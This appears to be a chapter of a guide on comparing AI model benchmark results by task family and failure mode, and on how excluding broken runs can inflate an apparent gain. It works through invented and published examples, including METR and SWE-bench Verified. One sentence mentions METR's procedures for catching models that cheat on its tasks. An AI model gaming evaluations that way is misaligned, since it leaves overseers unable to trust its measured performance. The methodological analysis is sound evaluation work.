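A milder veto would apply a non-inferiority margin to the severe tasks as a whole. It would allow that update's one new failure, since the fixes far outweigh it. It would reject the new model in the main invented comparison, where the loss on severe tasks is 20 points and could be as large as 34. But with only 40 severe tasks and a margin of 2 points, it would also reject an equally good model that happened to have one fix and one regression, because the confidence interval would include a loss of nearly 7 points.

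## How should results be divided by failure mode and task family?

An evaluator can divide a benchmark's results by type of task or by how the model failed. The type of task is known before any model runs. Each task belongs to a family, such as contract law or database repair, and its designers may have rated it easy or hard. The failure mode is known only afterwards, because somebody has to look at a failed run to tell whether the model gave a wrong answer, broke the required format, refused or did something harmful. Customers can look up their own kind of work in a breakdown by task family, while a breakdown by failure mode is more useful to an engineer deciding what to repair.

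A task family contains the same tasks for both models, so their scores on it are directly comparable. Each model fails a different set of tasks, and usually a different number, so percentages of failures are easy to misread.

### Shares and rates

Suppose, separately from the main invented comparison, that an old model fails 200 of 1,000 tasks, including 20 timeouts, and its successor fails 100 of the same 1,000, including 15 timeouts. Timeouts have risen from 10% to 15% of failures, but the timeout rate over all tasks has fallen from 2.0% to 1.5%, so users will run into fewer of them. The share rose only because other failures fell faster, from 180 to 85.

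In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sorted 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, by cause. Giving up too early caused 8 of GPT-4's failures and 16 of o1's, while repeating an action that had already failed caused 12 of GPT-4's and 2 of o1's. These counts come from samples of failures, and o1 failed fewer tasks. If it failed less than about half as often as GPT-4, it also gave up less often per task. Kwa and colleagues add that o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the two samples don't show how the models behave on the same work.

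An early failure can also hide a later one. In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026), weaker models often wrote programs that crashed while loading other software. Outdated commands caused a larger share of the stronger models' errors. But a program that crashes while loading never reaches its outdated commands, so the weaker models may have written just as many.

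Even the number of failures can be ambiguous. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, counts a run with no usable transcript as a failure in its main score but leaves it out of the failure-mode percentages. That is reasonable, since nobody can tell why such a run failed, but it makes the true percentages uncertain. If 10 of 100 failures had no transcript and 18 of the other 90 were classed as checking errors, the published share would be 20%, but the true share could be from 18% to 28%. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) reports each failure mode both per audit and per patient case, because one case can have several audits.

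A run can also fail in several ways at once. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers 3,211 failed runs by groups of AI agents. Of these, 42.9% are labeled with a failure of the moderator or hierarchy and 33.2% with a failure to recover from an early mistaken idea. Such percentages don't add up to 100, and removing one cause wouldn't necessarily make a run succeed.

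Some labels describe behaviour that has little to do with failing. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tests agents that repair software with a visual interface. Reviewers found gaps in how the agents checked their work in 82 of 84 sampled failures, but also in 36 of 41 sampled successes. An evaluator who labels only failures can't make this comparison and could mistake the gaps for the main problem.

### From four cells to a transition table

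A transition table extends the fourfold table by giving every failure mode its own row and column, so it also shows how the failures changed. Here is one for the invented comparison of 1,000 tasks, with the old model's results in the rows and the new model's in the columns:

| Old model ↓ / New model → | Solved | Wrong answer | Format error | Refusal | Harmful action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
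| Solved | 696 | 30 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 756 |
| Wrong answer | 60 | 80 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
| Format error | 30 | 14 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Refusal | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 26 |
| Harmful action | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 796 | 131 | 42 | 16 | 15 | 1,000 |

The first row still contains the 60 new regressions, and the first column contains the 100 fixed failures. The other 16 cells contain the 144 unchanged failures, 45 of which failed in a different way the second time.

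Harmful actions rose from 4 to 15. Only four of the new model's 15 are regressions. Another ten are on tasks that the old model also failed, eight by giving a wrong answer and two by refusing. For example, when asked to clear out duplicate customer records, the old model might list the wrong records, while the new model deletes them. Both runs fail, so the task falls under unchanged failures in the fourfold table. A developer who reviewed only the regressions would miss most of the new harmful actions.

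This is also a reason to label severity after the run as well as before. An evaluator who marks high-severity tasks in advance judges what is at stake in them, but a model can do harm on a task that looked routine.

To test a single failure mode, an evaluator can merge all the other outcomes and use McNemar's test. Fourteen tasks gained a harmful action and three lost one, a significant rise (*p* = 0.013). With one run per task, some of the changes in outcome are still due to chance. Running the old model twice and making a transition table from the two sets of results would show how many changes to expect without an update.

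### Strict and loose scoring

Xu and Wu's results on IFBench, the instruction-following benchmark, show how much a failure mode can explain. Xu and Wu put each of a model's 15,000 runs in one category:

| IFBench runs | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,418 | 9,696 | 9,111 |
| Wrong | 4,635 | 4,528 | 4,534 |
| Format failure | 945 | 771 | 1,352 |
| Refusal | 2 | 5 | 3 |
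| Strict score | 62.8% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| Loose score | 69.1% | 69.8% | 69.8% |

From GPT-5.5 to Sol, correct runs fell by 585, format failures rose by 581, and wrong answers rose by 6. These totals don't prove that the same runs went from correct to format failure, because a total can stay the same while the tasks behind it change. The loose score is better evidence. It applies the same checks after cleaning up small formatting differences, and Sol's loss on it is 0.04 points instead of 3.9. For each model, the gap between the two scores also matches the number of format failures to within a few runs.

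Whether this is a regression depends on who uses the answers. If a company's software requires an exact format and stops working when a reply has an extra line, the update breaks it about as badly as a wrong answer would, which is why Xu and Wu treat the strict score as the main one. A person reading the reply in a chat window would probably not notice the extra line. A company whose software already cleans up replies before using them is in a similar position to that reader, and a company without this step could consider adding it before rejecting the model.

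Fewer format failures can also account for part of a gain. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 1.9 points under strict scoring but by only about 0.7 under loose scoring, because more than half of the extra correct runs came from fewer format failures. For a customer moving directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol, the score falls by 2.0 points under strict scoring but rises by about 0.7 under loose scoring.

Sol lost a similar amount, 4.1 points, on Omni-MATH's olympiad problems, but formatting can't explain that loss. Format failures fell from 26 of 5,000 runs to none, while wrong answers rose by 229. The two drops therefore call for different responses. A company might work around the first drop with a few lines of code, but the second means that the model gets more maths problems wrong.

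### A subject with six questions

Xu and Wu also divide their 500 SuperGPQA questions into 13 subjects. These slices existed before the test, so they avoid the problem with shares, but some are tiny:

| Subject | Tasks | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military science | 4 | −27.5 points | +16.0 points |
| Law | 6 | +24.0 | −6.0 |
| History | 16 | +19.1 | −1.4 |
| Medicine | 57 | −3.2 | +6.2 |
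| Engineering | 135 | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Science | 180 | +0.6 | −0.5 |

The law row covers only six questions, too few to conclude that GPT-5.5 was a breakthrough for lawyers or that Sol was a step back. A single question going from always wrong to always right would raise the score by 16.7 points. Running each question 50 times makes the pass rates on those six fairly precise, but it gives no information about any other legal question.

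Suppose the change in pass rate typically varies by 25 points from one question to another. The standard error of the average change is then 25/√6, or about 10 points, for the six law questions, and 25/√180, or about 2 points, for the 180 science questions. With only six questions, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.6 standard errors each way instead of the usual two, or about 26 points, so even a 24-point gain in law would be compatible with no improvement. A reader should therefore check how many questions are behind any claim that a model got worse at a subject, including Cacioli's finding that one updated model did worse in physics and another in law.

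The larger slices are more informative. Between GPT-5.4 and Sol, the score rose by 8.4 points on the 156 questions labelled easy and by 0.1 on the 140 labelled hard. The easy questions accounted for about 70% of the total gain of 3.8 points, which most people wouldn't expect of a new flagship model. The labels may not reflect how hard the questions are for these models, though, since GPT-5.4 scored lower on the easy questions (64.0%) than on the medium ones (69.8%).

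### Testing many slices

If an evaluator tests 13 subjects at the 5% level and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a subject's *p*-value must be below 0.38% to count as significant. Holm's method, which Toloka used in its comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, is never stricter than Bonferroni and can detect more changes. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5%/13, the next with 5%/12 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit.

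Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm, which makes sense if each flagged slice could block a release. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Xu and Wu used for single tasks, instead limits the share of flagged slices that are false alarms. It suits an engineer who wants a list of slices to investigate and can tolerate a few mistakes. With all three methods, the evaluator has to count every slice they looked at, including those left out of the published table.

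A correction makes the evaluator more cautious about a small slice but doesn't give a better estimate for it. Partial pooling does. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) describes it as a compromise between analysing every group separately and throwing all the data together. Each slice's estimate moves towards the overall average, and small slices move furthest:

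- estimate = overall change + *w* × (slice's own change − overall change)
- *w* = *T*² / (*T*² + *S*² / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks in the slice, *S* is how much the change varies from task to task, and *T* is how much the true change varies from slice to slice. An evaluator would normally estimate *S* and *T* from the data. With assumed values of 25 and 5 points, Xu and Wu's figures for GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, where the overall change was +2.3 points, become:

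| Subject | Tasks | Own change | Weight *w* | Partially pooled change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military science | 4 | −27.5 points | 0.14 | −1.8 points |
| Law | 6 | +24.0 | 0.19 | +6.5 |
| Medicine | 57 | −3.2 | 0.70 | −1.5 |
| Science | 180 | +0.6 | 0.88 | +0.8 |

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a model of this kind to stabilise the results of a 200-question test that shares a benchmark with tests of 10,000 and 20,000 questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study of whether access to AI helps beginners with laboratory work, analysed five tasks both separately and with partial pooling. The researchers chose a pooled model after checking how well each model predicted results not used to fit it.

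Partial pooling treats an unusual result as probably luck. If a new model really had become much worse at a small and dangerous family of tasks, the pooled estimate would understate the loss. For high-severity slices, an evaluator should also publish the unpooled result and preferably write more tasks for them.

### Related tasks

Benchmark designers often write several versions of a task, or take many bugs from one software project. A model that can solve one of these related tasks will probably solve the others, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated tasks. The tests described so far don't account for this, because they treat every task as separate evidence.

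If every family has *m* tasks and the changes on any two tasks in a family have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the mean change is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be if the changes were uncorrelated. In the invented comparison, the gain of 4.0 points had a standard error of 1.26 points. If the 1,000 tasks came from 100 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 2.8 times as large and the standard error would rise to 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about −0.1 to 8.1 points, so the gain would no longer be significant.

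An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can calculate the standard error from each family's total change instead of each task's change. Statisticians call this clustering. Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the data and recalculates the result. They drew families first, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, so the interval reflected variation at all three levels.

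Results from repeated runs of the same task are related too. Using METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that, when every task has the same number of runs, wrongly counting each run as a new task doesn't change the mean. It changes only the error bars, so an evaluator can't detect the mistake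 from the score.

### How METR weights task families

Task families also affect the score. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Its test suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 tasks each. If every task had equal weight, the largest family would count 20 times as much as a family with one task, perhaps only because its variations were easy to write.

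METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 therefore gets a weight of 1/4, and the family as a whole gets 4. Nguyen and Fithian compare this with the two obvious alternatives:

| Weight per task | Family of 16 tasks | Family of 1 task | What the average describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | A task drawn at random |
| 1/√(family size) | 4 | 1 | A compromise |
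| 1/(family size) | 1 | 1 | A family drawn at random |

Each weighting measures something different, so no statistical test can show which is right. Equal weights per task make sense if the number of tasks in a family reflects how often such work comes up, but equal weights per family are better if it only reflects how many versions somebody had time to write. Square-root weighting has no such clear interpretation, but it prevents a large family from dominating without letting a single odd task count as much as 16 related ones. Nguyen and Fithian tested their own method of estimating time horizons under all three weightings, and it outperformed the existing method each time. A developer could test a claimed improvement the same way.

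Weighting can't make up for a lack of tasks. METR (2026) left out the 34 public tasks, about 15% of the suite, in case models had seen them in training. Most models' time horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop was mostly due to removing a handful of long research-engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

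### When the mix of tasks changes

A slice can also reveal that a higher average is an illusion. In this invented example, which again is separate from the main one, a developer tests its new model on an updated benchmark with more easy tasks:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 380 of 400 (95%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) |
| New model | 720 of 800 (90%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |

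The new model scores lower than the old one on both easy and hard tasks, but its mean score is 16 points higher. This is Simpson's paradox, in which every group changes in one direction and the overall mean changes in the other. It arises because the old model's mean comes mostly from hard tasks and the new model's mostly from easy ones. If easy and hard tasks were weighted equally, the old model would score 67.5% and the new one 60.0%.

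Simpson's paradox can't occur in a properly paired comparison, where both models attempt the same tasks. Each slice then has the same weight in both averages, so a model that is worse on every slice must be worse overall. The paradox can occur when a developer compares a new score with one published before the benchmark changed.

METR (2026) showed how much such a change can matter when it expanded its task suite in January. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and revised 53. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. When METR retested some of the same models, the estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and by 35% for another, but rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a small part to new testing software.

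The size of the improvement depends heavily on the tasks. On the old suite, GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 (138 minutes against 8.5). On the new suite, it was 59 times (214 minutes against 3.6). Dividing GPT-5's new figure by GPT-4's old one would give 25, which is wrong for both suites. The change of suite didn't alter the ranking at the top, so this isn't a case of Simpson's paradox.

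### Deciding why a run failed

A task's family is usually recorded, but someone has to judge how a run failed. Most researchers begin with a taxonomy, a list of failure modes with definitions. The best-known taxonomy for cooperating agents is MAST (2025), which sorts 14 modes into three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) derives four patterns from 900 transcripts: acting before looking at the data, replacing missing information with a plausible guess, being misled by irrelevant material, and breaking down when the work gets complicated.

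A list of failure modes made for one kind of system may not fit another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of their failures have no counterpart in MAST, while three MAST modes, including a lost conversation history, don't arise, because the agents share no history. Comparing two models therefore requires the same list for both, with an "unknown" option, as in *CUA-SWE*, for runs where the evidence doesn't identify the failure mode.

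Even trained people disagree about why a run failed. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more than by chance and 1 if they always agree. MAST's creators reached 0.88 after repeatedly refining their definitions together. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software experience did a practice round, then classified failures using four categories based on MAST. Their kappa was 0.62 for the main cause of failure, and all three picked the same step as the place where the run went wrong 74% of the time. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), experts reached only 0.398 on one judgement, about mistakes such as stating a count without confirming it.

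Reading transcripts by hand is also slow, so researchers increasingly have a language model do it. *Ask Your Advisor* cites a kappa of 0.77 and an accuracy of 94% for MAST's AI judge against experts, and reports 87.5% agreement on the main label in its own check. An AI judge needs the full record of the run. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three judges saw only the final response and the correct answer. They struggled to recognize crashes and timeouts and disagreed about finer distinctions. About 75% of the failures in that study produced no error message, only a plausible but unusable answer.

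An accuracy of about 90% can still be too low for a rare failure mode. In the invented comparison, harmful actions rose from 4 to 15. Suppose a judge catches 80% of them but mislabels 5% of other failures as harmful actions. It would count about 15 for the old model (3 real and 12 false) and 21 for the new one (12 real and 9 false). Harmful actions nearly quadrupled, but the judge's figures show a rise of only about 40%. If people checked every run the judge flagged, they would remove the false alarms but not find the harmful actions it missed. METR uses a similar procedure to catch models that cheat on its tasks. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them.

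Labelling errors also make some tasks in a transition table appear to change failure mode when they didn't. If a judge is right 94% of the time and its errors are independent, it will label both runs of a task correctly only 88% of the time. Of the 99 tasks in the invented table that really failed the same way in both runs, about 11 would appear to have changed.

### Keeping the labeller the same, and blind

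Labelling errors distort the comparison more if they differ between the two models. This can happen when the developer labelled the old model's failures last year and uses a newer AI judge for the new model's. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes a new judge that is uniformly harsher from one that weights the criteria differently. An evaluator can correct for uniform harshness by adjusting the old scores, but no single adjustment corrects for different weights, because some scores rise and others fall. It is safer to keep the old transcripts and have one version of the judge label both sets.

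A labeller's expectations can have a similar effect. Many failures are ambiguous, such as when an agent deletes a file it had some reason to think was temporary. A labeller who knows which model produced each run and believes the new one is safer may call this a wrong answer from the new model but a harmful action from the old one. If the labeller in the example above mistook 5% of the old model's other failures for harmful actions but none of the new model's, the count of harmful actions would fall from 15 to 12, although the real number rose from 4 to 15.

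To prevent this, an evaluator can remove the models' names, mix their transcripts in random order and reveal the names only after the labels are final. Google's researchers hid the identities of the AI tutors they were comparing when they labelled experts' comments for *LearnLM* (2024), to avoid bias. They didn't measure how much difference this made. A person or an AI judge may still recognize a model by its style, but hiding the names takes very little work.

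### Finding slices automatically

A written list contains only the problems that somebody thought of. Slice discovery methods search the results for groups of related tasks on which a model does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires that a group's error rate exceed the overall rate by a chosen amount, and that its members be similar enough for a person to see what they have in common. Without the similarity requirement, a program could return all the failures as one slice.

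Early methods relied on existing labels, such as a task's subject or source, so they could find only weaknesses that matched one of those labels, according to *BehaviorBox* (2025), which introduces a method for finding fine differences between two language models. *EvalTree* (2025) describes weaknesses in plain language, for example "analyzing geometric relationships using trigonometric principles". *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduces the human work by having the program choose which errors a person should check. In tests on toxic comments, it found several known slices (groups of related errors) with competitive accuracy, using 2% to 10% of the labels.

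*ProbeLLM* (2026) comes closest to what a model comparison needs. It groups failures by topic and tracks the groups across versions to separate weaknesses that an update fixed from those that persist. The remaining weaknesses of newer models tend to be in very specialized areas of science. For example, one group of GPT-5.2's failures concerns a detail of electron paramagnetic resonance, a technique for studying molecules with unpaired electrons.

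An evaluator comparing two models could search for groups with many new regressions instead of many failures, but the search will usually find one even if the regressions are spread at random. If the invented benchmark's 1,000 tasks were divided at random into 50 groups of 20, the average group would contain 1.2 of the 60 regressions. The chance that some group had at least four, more than three times the average, would still be roughly three in four, and a person shown those tasks could probably think of something they had in common. An evaluator who finds such a group should write down what defines it, collect new tasks that fit the description and run both models on them.

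## How can leaving out runs create an apparent gain?

Every score so far in the invented comparison counts all 1,000 tasks. Leaving out failures would raise a score even if the model stayed the same. The old model solves 756 tasks and fails 244, for a score of 75.6%. If its developer excluded 50 of those failures, the score would be 756/950, or 79.6%. The new model also scores 79.6%, so the developer could report the full 4.0-point gain without changing the old model.

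An evaluator can have an honest reason to leave out runs. Some runs end because a container crashes or a connection drops, and it would be unfair to blame the model for these infrastructure failures. They can be hard to tell from the model's own failures, but even if the evaluator labels every run correctly, the exclusions can create part of an apparent gain.

### Three gains from the same runs

Suppose that 10 of the old model's 244 failures and 30 of the new model's 204 were infrastructure failures, all on different tasks. The evaluator could treat them in three ways:

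| Treatment of the 40 runs | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 756/1,000 = 75.6% | 796/1,000 = 79.6% | 4.0 points |
| Exclude each model's own | 756/990 = 76.4% | 796/970 = 82.1% | 5.7 points |
| Use the common set | 744/960 = 77.5% | 792/960 = 82.5% | 5.0 points |

The common set is the 960 tasks on which both models have a valid result. It leaves out 12 tasks that the old model solved but on which the new model's run broke down, and 4 tasks where the reverse happened. Neither model solved the other 24 excluded tasks.

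On the common set, the number of fixed failures also falls from 100 to 96, and the number of new regressions from 60 to 48. Therefore, 12 of the original 60 regressions were tasks on which the new model never got a fair attempt. An engineer looking for the cause of the regressions would waste time on those 12.

These comparisons are easiest to defend when the evaluator chooses the rule for the common set in advance. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents that do security work, counts a pair of runs only if the infrastructure worked in both, and reports which pairs it excluded and why.

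### Why separate exclusions exaggerate the gain

Leaving out tasks changes a score only if the model does better or worse on them than on the rest:

- score on all tasks = score on kept tasks + share left out × (score on tasks left out − score on kept tasks)

The old model has 990 valid results, 960 on the common set and 30 on tasks where only the new model's run broke down. It solved 12 of those 30, or 40.0%. The new model has 970 valid results, including 10 outside the common set, and it solved 4 of those, also 40.0%. The formula then gives:

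- old model: 77.5% + (30/990) × (40.0% − 77.5%) = 77.5% − 1.1 = 76.4%
- new model: 82.5% + (10/970) × (40.0% − 82.5%) = 82.5% − 0.4 = 82.1%
- gain: 5.0 + 1.1 − 0.4 = 5.7 points

The extra 1.1 points come from the new model's exclusions. Its runs broke down mostly on hard tasks, so excluding them removed those tasks from its score, while the old model's score still includes its 18 failures on them. The old model's exclusions likewise removed 10 hard tasks from its score, which reduces the gain by 0.4 points.

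A reader who knows how many failures an evaluator left out can also calculate the gain with every failure counted. Leaving out failures raises a score by the share of runs left out times the resulting score. The increase is 3% of 82.1%, or 2.5 points, for the new model and 1% of 76.4%, or 0.8 points, for the old one. Leaving out failures therefore raised the gain by 1.7 points, from 4.0 to 5.7.

The distortion therefore depends on whether the two models lose runs at different rates, which they often do. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety benchmark for office agents, scores pairs of runs. Counting pairs with a void run as failures lowers scores by 0.2 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. GPT-6 Luna's score drops the most, from 64.6% to 56.9%. A reader comparing Luna with a model that lost almost no runs could mistake most of those 7.7 points for skill.

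Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme case in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a check of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. On three of them, the score depended on whether the evaluator divided the number of correct answers by the number of questions or by the number of valid answers. The two scores for the same outputs differed by as much as 99.8 points. A gap that large is possible only if the model gave very few valid answers and nearly all of them were correct.

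### Worst-case bounds

Nobody knows how the 40 broken runs would have ended, but each would have been either a pass or a failure. The evaluator can find the smallest possible gain by assuming that the old model would have passed all 10 of its missing runs and the new model would have failed all 30. The opposite assumptions give the largest possible gain:

- smallest gain = (796 − 766) / 1,000 = 3.0 points
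- largest gain = (826 − 756) / 1,000 = 7.0 points

These limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. They are 4.0 points apart, which is the number of missing results divided by the number of tasks. They hold whatever the reason the runs broke down, but they don't account for chance. In the worst case, the comparison would have 96 fixes and 66 regressions, and McNemar's test would give a *p*-value of about 0.02, so the new model's lead would still be significant. Allowing for both chance and the missing results, the gain could be anything from about 0.5 to 9.5 points.

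When few results are missing, the bounds are narrow enough to show whether the missing results could change the conclusion. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) lacked one of 720 results on coding tasks. Counting it as a pass instead of a failure moved the measured effect by 1/240, or 0.42 percentage points. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of AI housing recommendations, 3.1% of calls returned nothing the software could read. The rate was 0.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the study's main percentages was 39.0% without the failed calls, with bounds of 37.8% and 41.0%.

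When many results are missing, the bounds are too wide to be much use. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how agents fail on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They first filtered out about 27% of the runs as infrastructure failures. If an agent had that share of its runs removed and solved 70% of the rest, its score over all its runs could be anywhere from 51% to 78%.

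### When is exclusion harmless?

If an evaluator leaves out the same tasks for both models, the comparison on the remaining tasks is still like for like, although the gain might have been different on the missing tasks.

Even if the models lose different tasks, excluding runs is harmless on average when the breakdowns are unrelated to how the runs would have ended. Statisticians call such results missing completely at random. A power cut that stops whichever runs are in progress comes close to this.

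A weaker condition, confusingly called "missing at random", allows breakdowns to depend on things the evaluator can observe, such as the size of a software project. But among projects of the same size, a run that would have passed must be as likely to break down as one that would have failed. The evaluator can then estimate the missing results from similar tasks.

In the invented comparison, the other model's result suggests how hard each missing task was. On the common set, the new model solves 93.5% of the tasks that the old one solved and 44.4% of those it failed. Of the new model's 30 missing tasks, the old model solved 12 and failed 18, so the new model would be expected to solve about 19. By the same calculation, the old model would be expected to solve about 5 of its 10 missing tasks. The estimated gain over all 1,000 tasks is then 5.4 points, a little more than on the common set,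 because the missing tasks are harder than average and hard tasks leave more room for improvement.

Excluding a run is most misleading when it broke down because it was going badly. For example, a model stuck in a loop may fill the computer's memory until the container crashes. Excluding that run removes what would probably have been a failure. No test on the remaining results can rule this out, because the results that would show it are missing. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study comparing languages, therefore allows an entire record to be dropped only if it is a duplicate or if the breakdown is shown to be unrelated to the condition being tested.

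But counting every broken run as a failure can also distort a comparison. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), which compares agents' performance across languages, infrastructure failures made up 8.5% of all runs and came in clusters. One server that was slow to start could break most of the runs for one skill in one language. Grading those runs as failures would have made the agents look bad at whichever languages happened to be affected. Removing them changed the study's earlier estimates more than any other single revision.

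### What clinical trials do

Medical researchers have long had to deal with patients who drop out. Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to surgery and 100 to drugs, and the surgery has no effect on survival. Twenty patients die in each group, but ten of those in the surgery group die while waiting for their operation. If the researchers exclude these ten because they never had surgery, the surgery group's death rate is 10/90, or 11%, compared with 20% for drugs, so surgery seems to prevent almost half of the deaths.

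To avoid this, researchers use intention-to-treat analysis. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that it includes all participants in their originally assigned groups, whether or not they used the treatment. A per-protocol analysis includes only those who followed the plan. Roughly, counting broken runs as failures is like intention-to-treat analysis, and using the common set is like per-protocol analysis.

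The comparison isn't perfect, because a patient who stops taking a drug can still return for a check-up, whereas a crashed run has no result. An evaluator can't use intention-to-treat analysis to find out what that result would have been. Unlike a doctor whose patient has died, though, the evaluator can often run the task again.

Some AI researchers report both analyses. For one experiment, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) gives failed responses preset values in the first analysis and uses only the repeats that succeeded for every model in the second. A result counts as confirmed only if both analyses support it, and one kind of claim must also hold under Manski bounds. No results were missing, so the choice of analysis made no difference.

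Whether to count errors as wrong answers depends on what the score is meant to measure. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own benchmark tests, compared companies that host the same open models. It retried each failed request up to three times and scored any remaining error as a wrong answer. This makes sense for a customer choosing a host, who would encounter those errors too. For its public model scores, Epoch AI normally resolves all errors first, because readers of those scores want to know about the model rather than the host.

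Medical reviewers judging a trial check whether researchers have results for "nearly all" participants, meaning that too few are missing to change the direction of the effect (*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, 2026). For continuous measurements, results for 95% of participants, or sometimes 90%, can be enough. The invented comparison meets the "nearly all" standard because even the worst case leaves a gain of 3.0 points. It wouldn't if the original gain had been 0.5 points.

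Trial reports usually include a flow diagram as well, which the CONSORT reporting guidelines recommend. It shows how many people entered each group, how many dropped out and how many the researchers analysed. For the invented comparison, a table can do the same job:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Infrastructure failures | 10 | 30 |
| Valid results | 990 | 970 |
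| Solved | 756 | 796 |
| Valid results on the common set | 960 | 960 |
| Solved on the common set | 744 | 792 |

A reader can calculate all three gains and the worst-case bounds from these twelve numbers.

### The 23 missing tasks on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) announced that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. The score covers only 477 of them, because OpenAI left out 23 tasks whose solutions didn't reliably pass on its infrastructure. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had reported 74.5% on all 500 tasks and noted that OpenAI's scores came from a smaller set.

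GPT-5 solved 74.9% of 477 tasks, or about 357. If it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its full score would be 357/500. If it would have solved them all, the score would be 380/500. The same calculation works for OpenAI's earlier models:

| Model | Published score | Tasks | Possible score on all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 477 | 52.1% to 56.7% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 477 | 65.9% to 70.5% |
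| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 477 | 71.5% to 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 500 | 74.5% |

OpenAI published the lower figure for GPT-4.1 but did not give one in its GPT-5 announcement. It did list the 23 tasks by name, so anyone with Anthropic's result on each task could calculate Opus 4.1's score on the same 477 tasks.

OpenAI left out the same tasks for o3 and GPT-5, so the exclusions don't make the 5.8-point gain between them an unfair comparison. (GPT-5 also had an extra prompt telling it to check its work, which OpenAI says didn't help o3.) But we can't tell from the published scores whether GPT-5 beat Opus 4.1. To match Opus on the full set, GPT-5 would have to solve about two thirds of the missing tasks. Even with results on those tasks, we would know little about which model is better, because the published scores differ by only 0.4 points and the standard error of a paired comparison on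 500 tasks is typically around 1.9 points.

Excluding tasks can also make almost no difference to the score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes runs that leave out 16 tasks, typically because their tests need internet access or their software versions conflict. To check the effect, Epoch used another group's results for GPT-5 Mini, which scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks and 59.8% without the 16. This implies that the model solved about 10 of the 16, close to its rate on the rest.

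These exclusions could raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if it solved every other task and none of the 16. Epoch expects a much smaller effect, since 11 of the 16 had been solved in at least one earlier run. This suggests that the lower bound of 71.5% for GPT-5 is too pessimistic, though OpenAI's 23 tasks may differ in kind from Epoch's 16.

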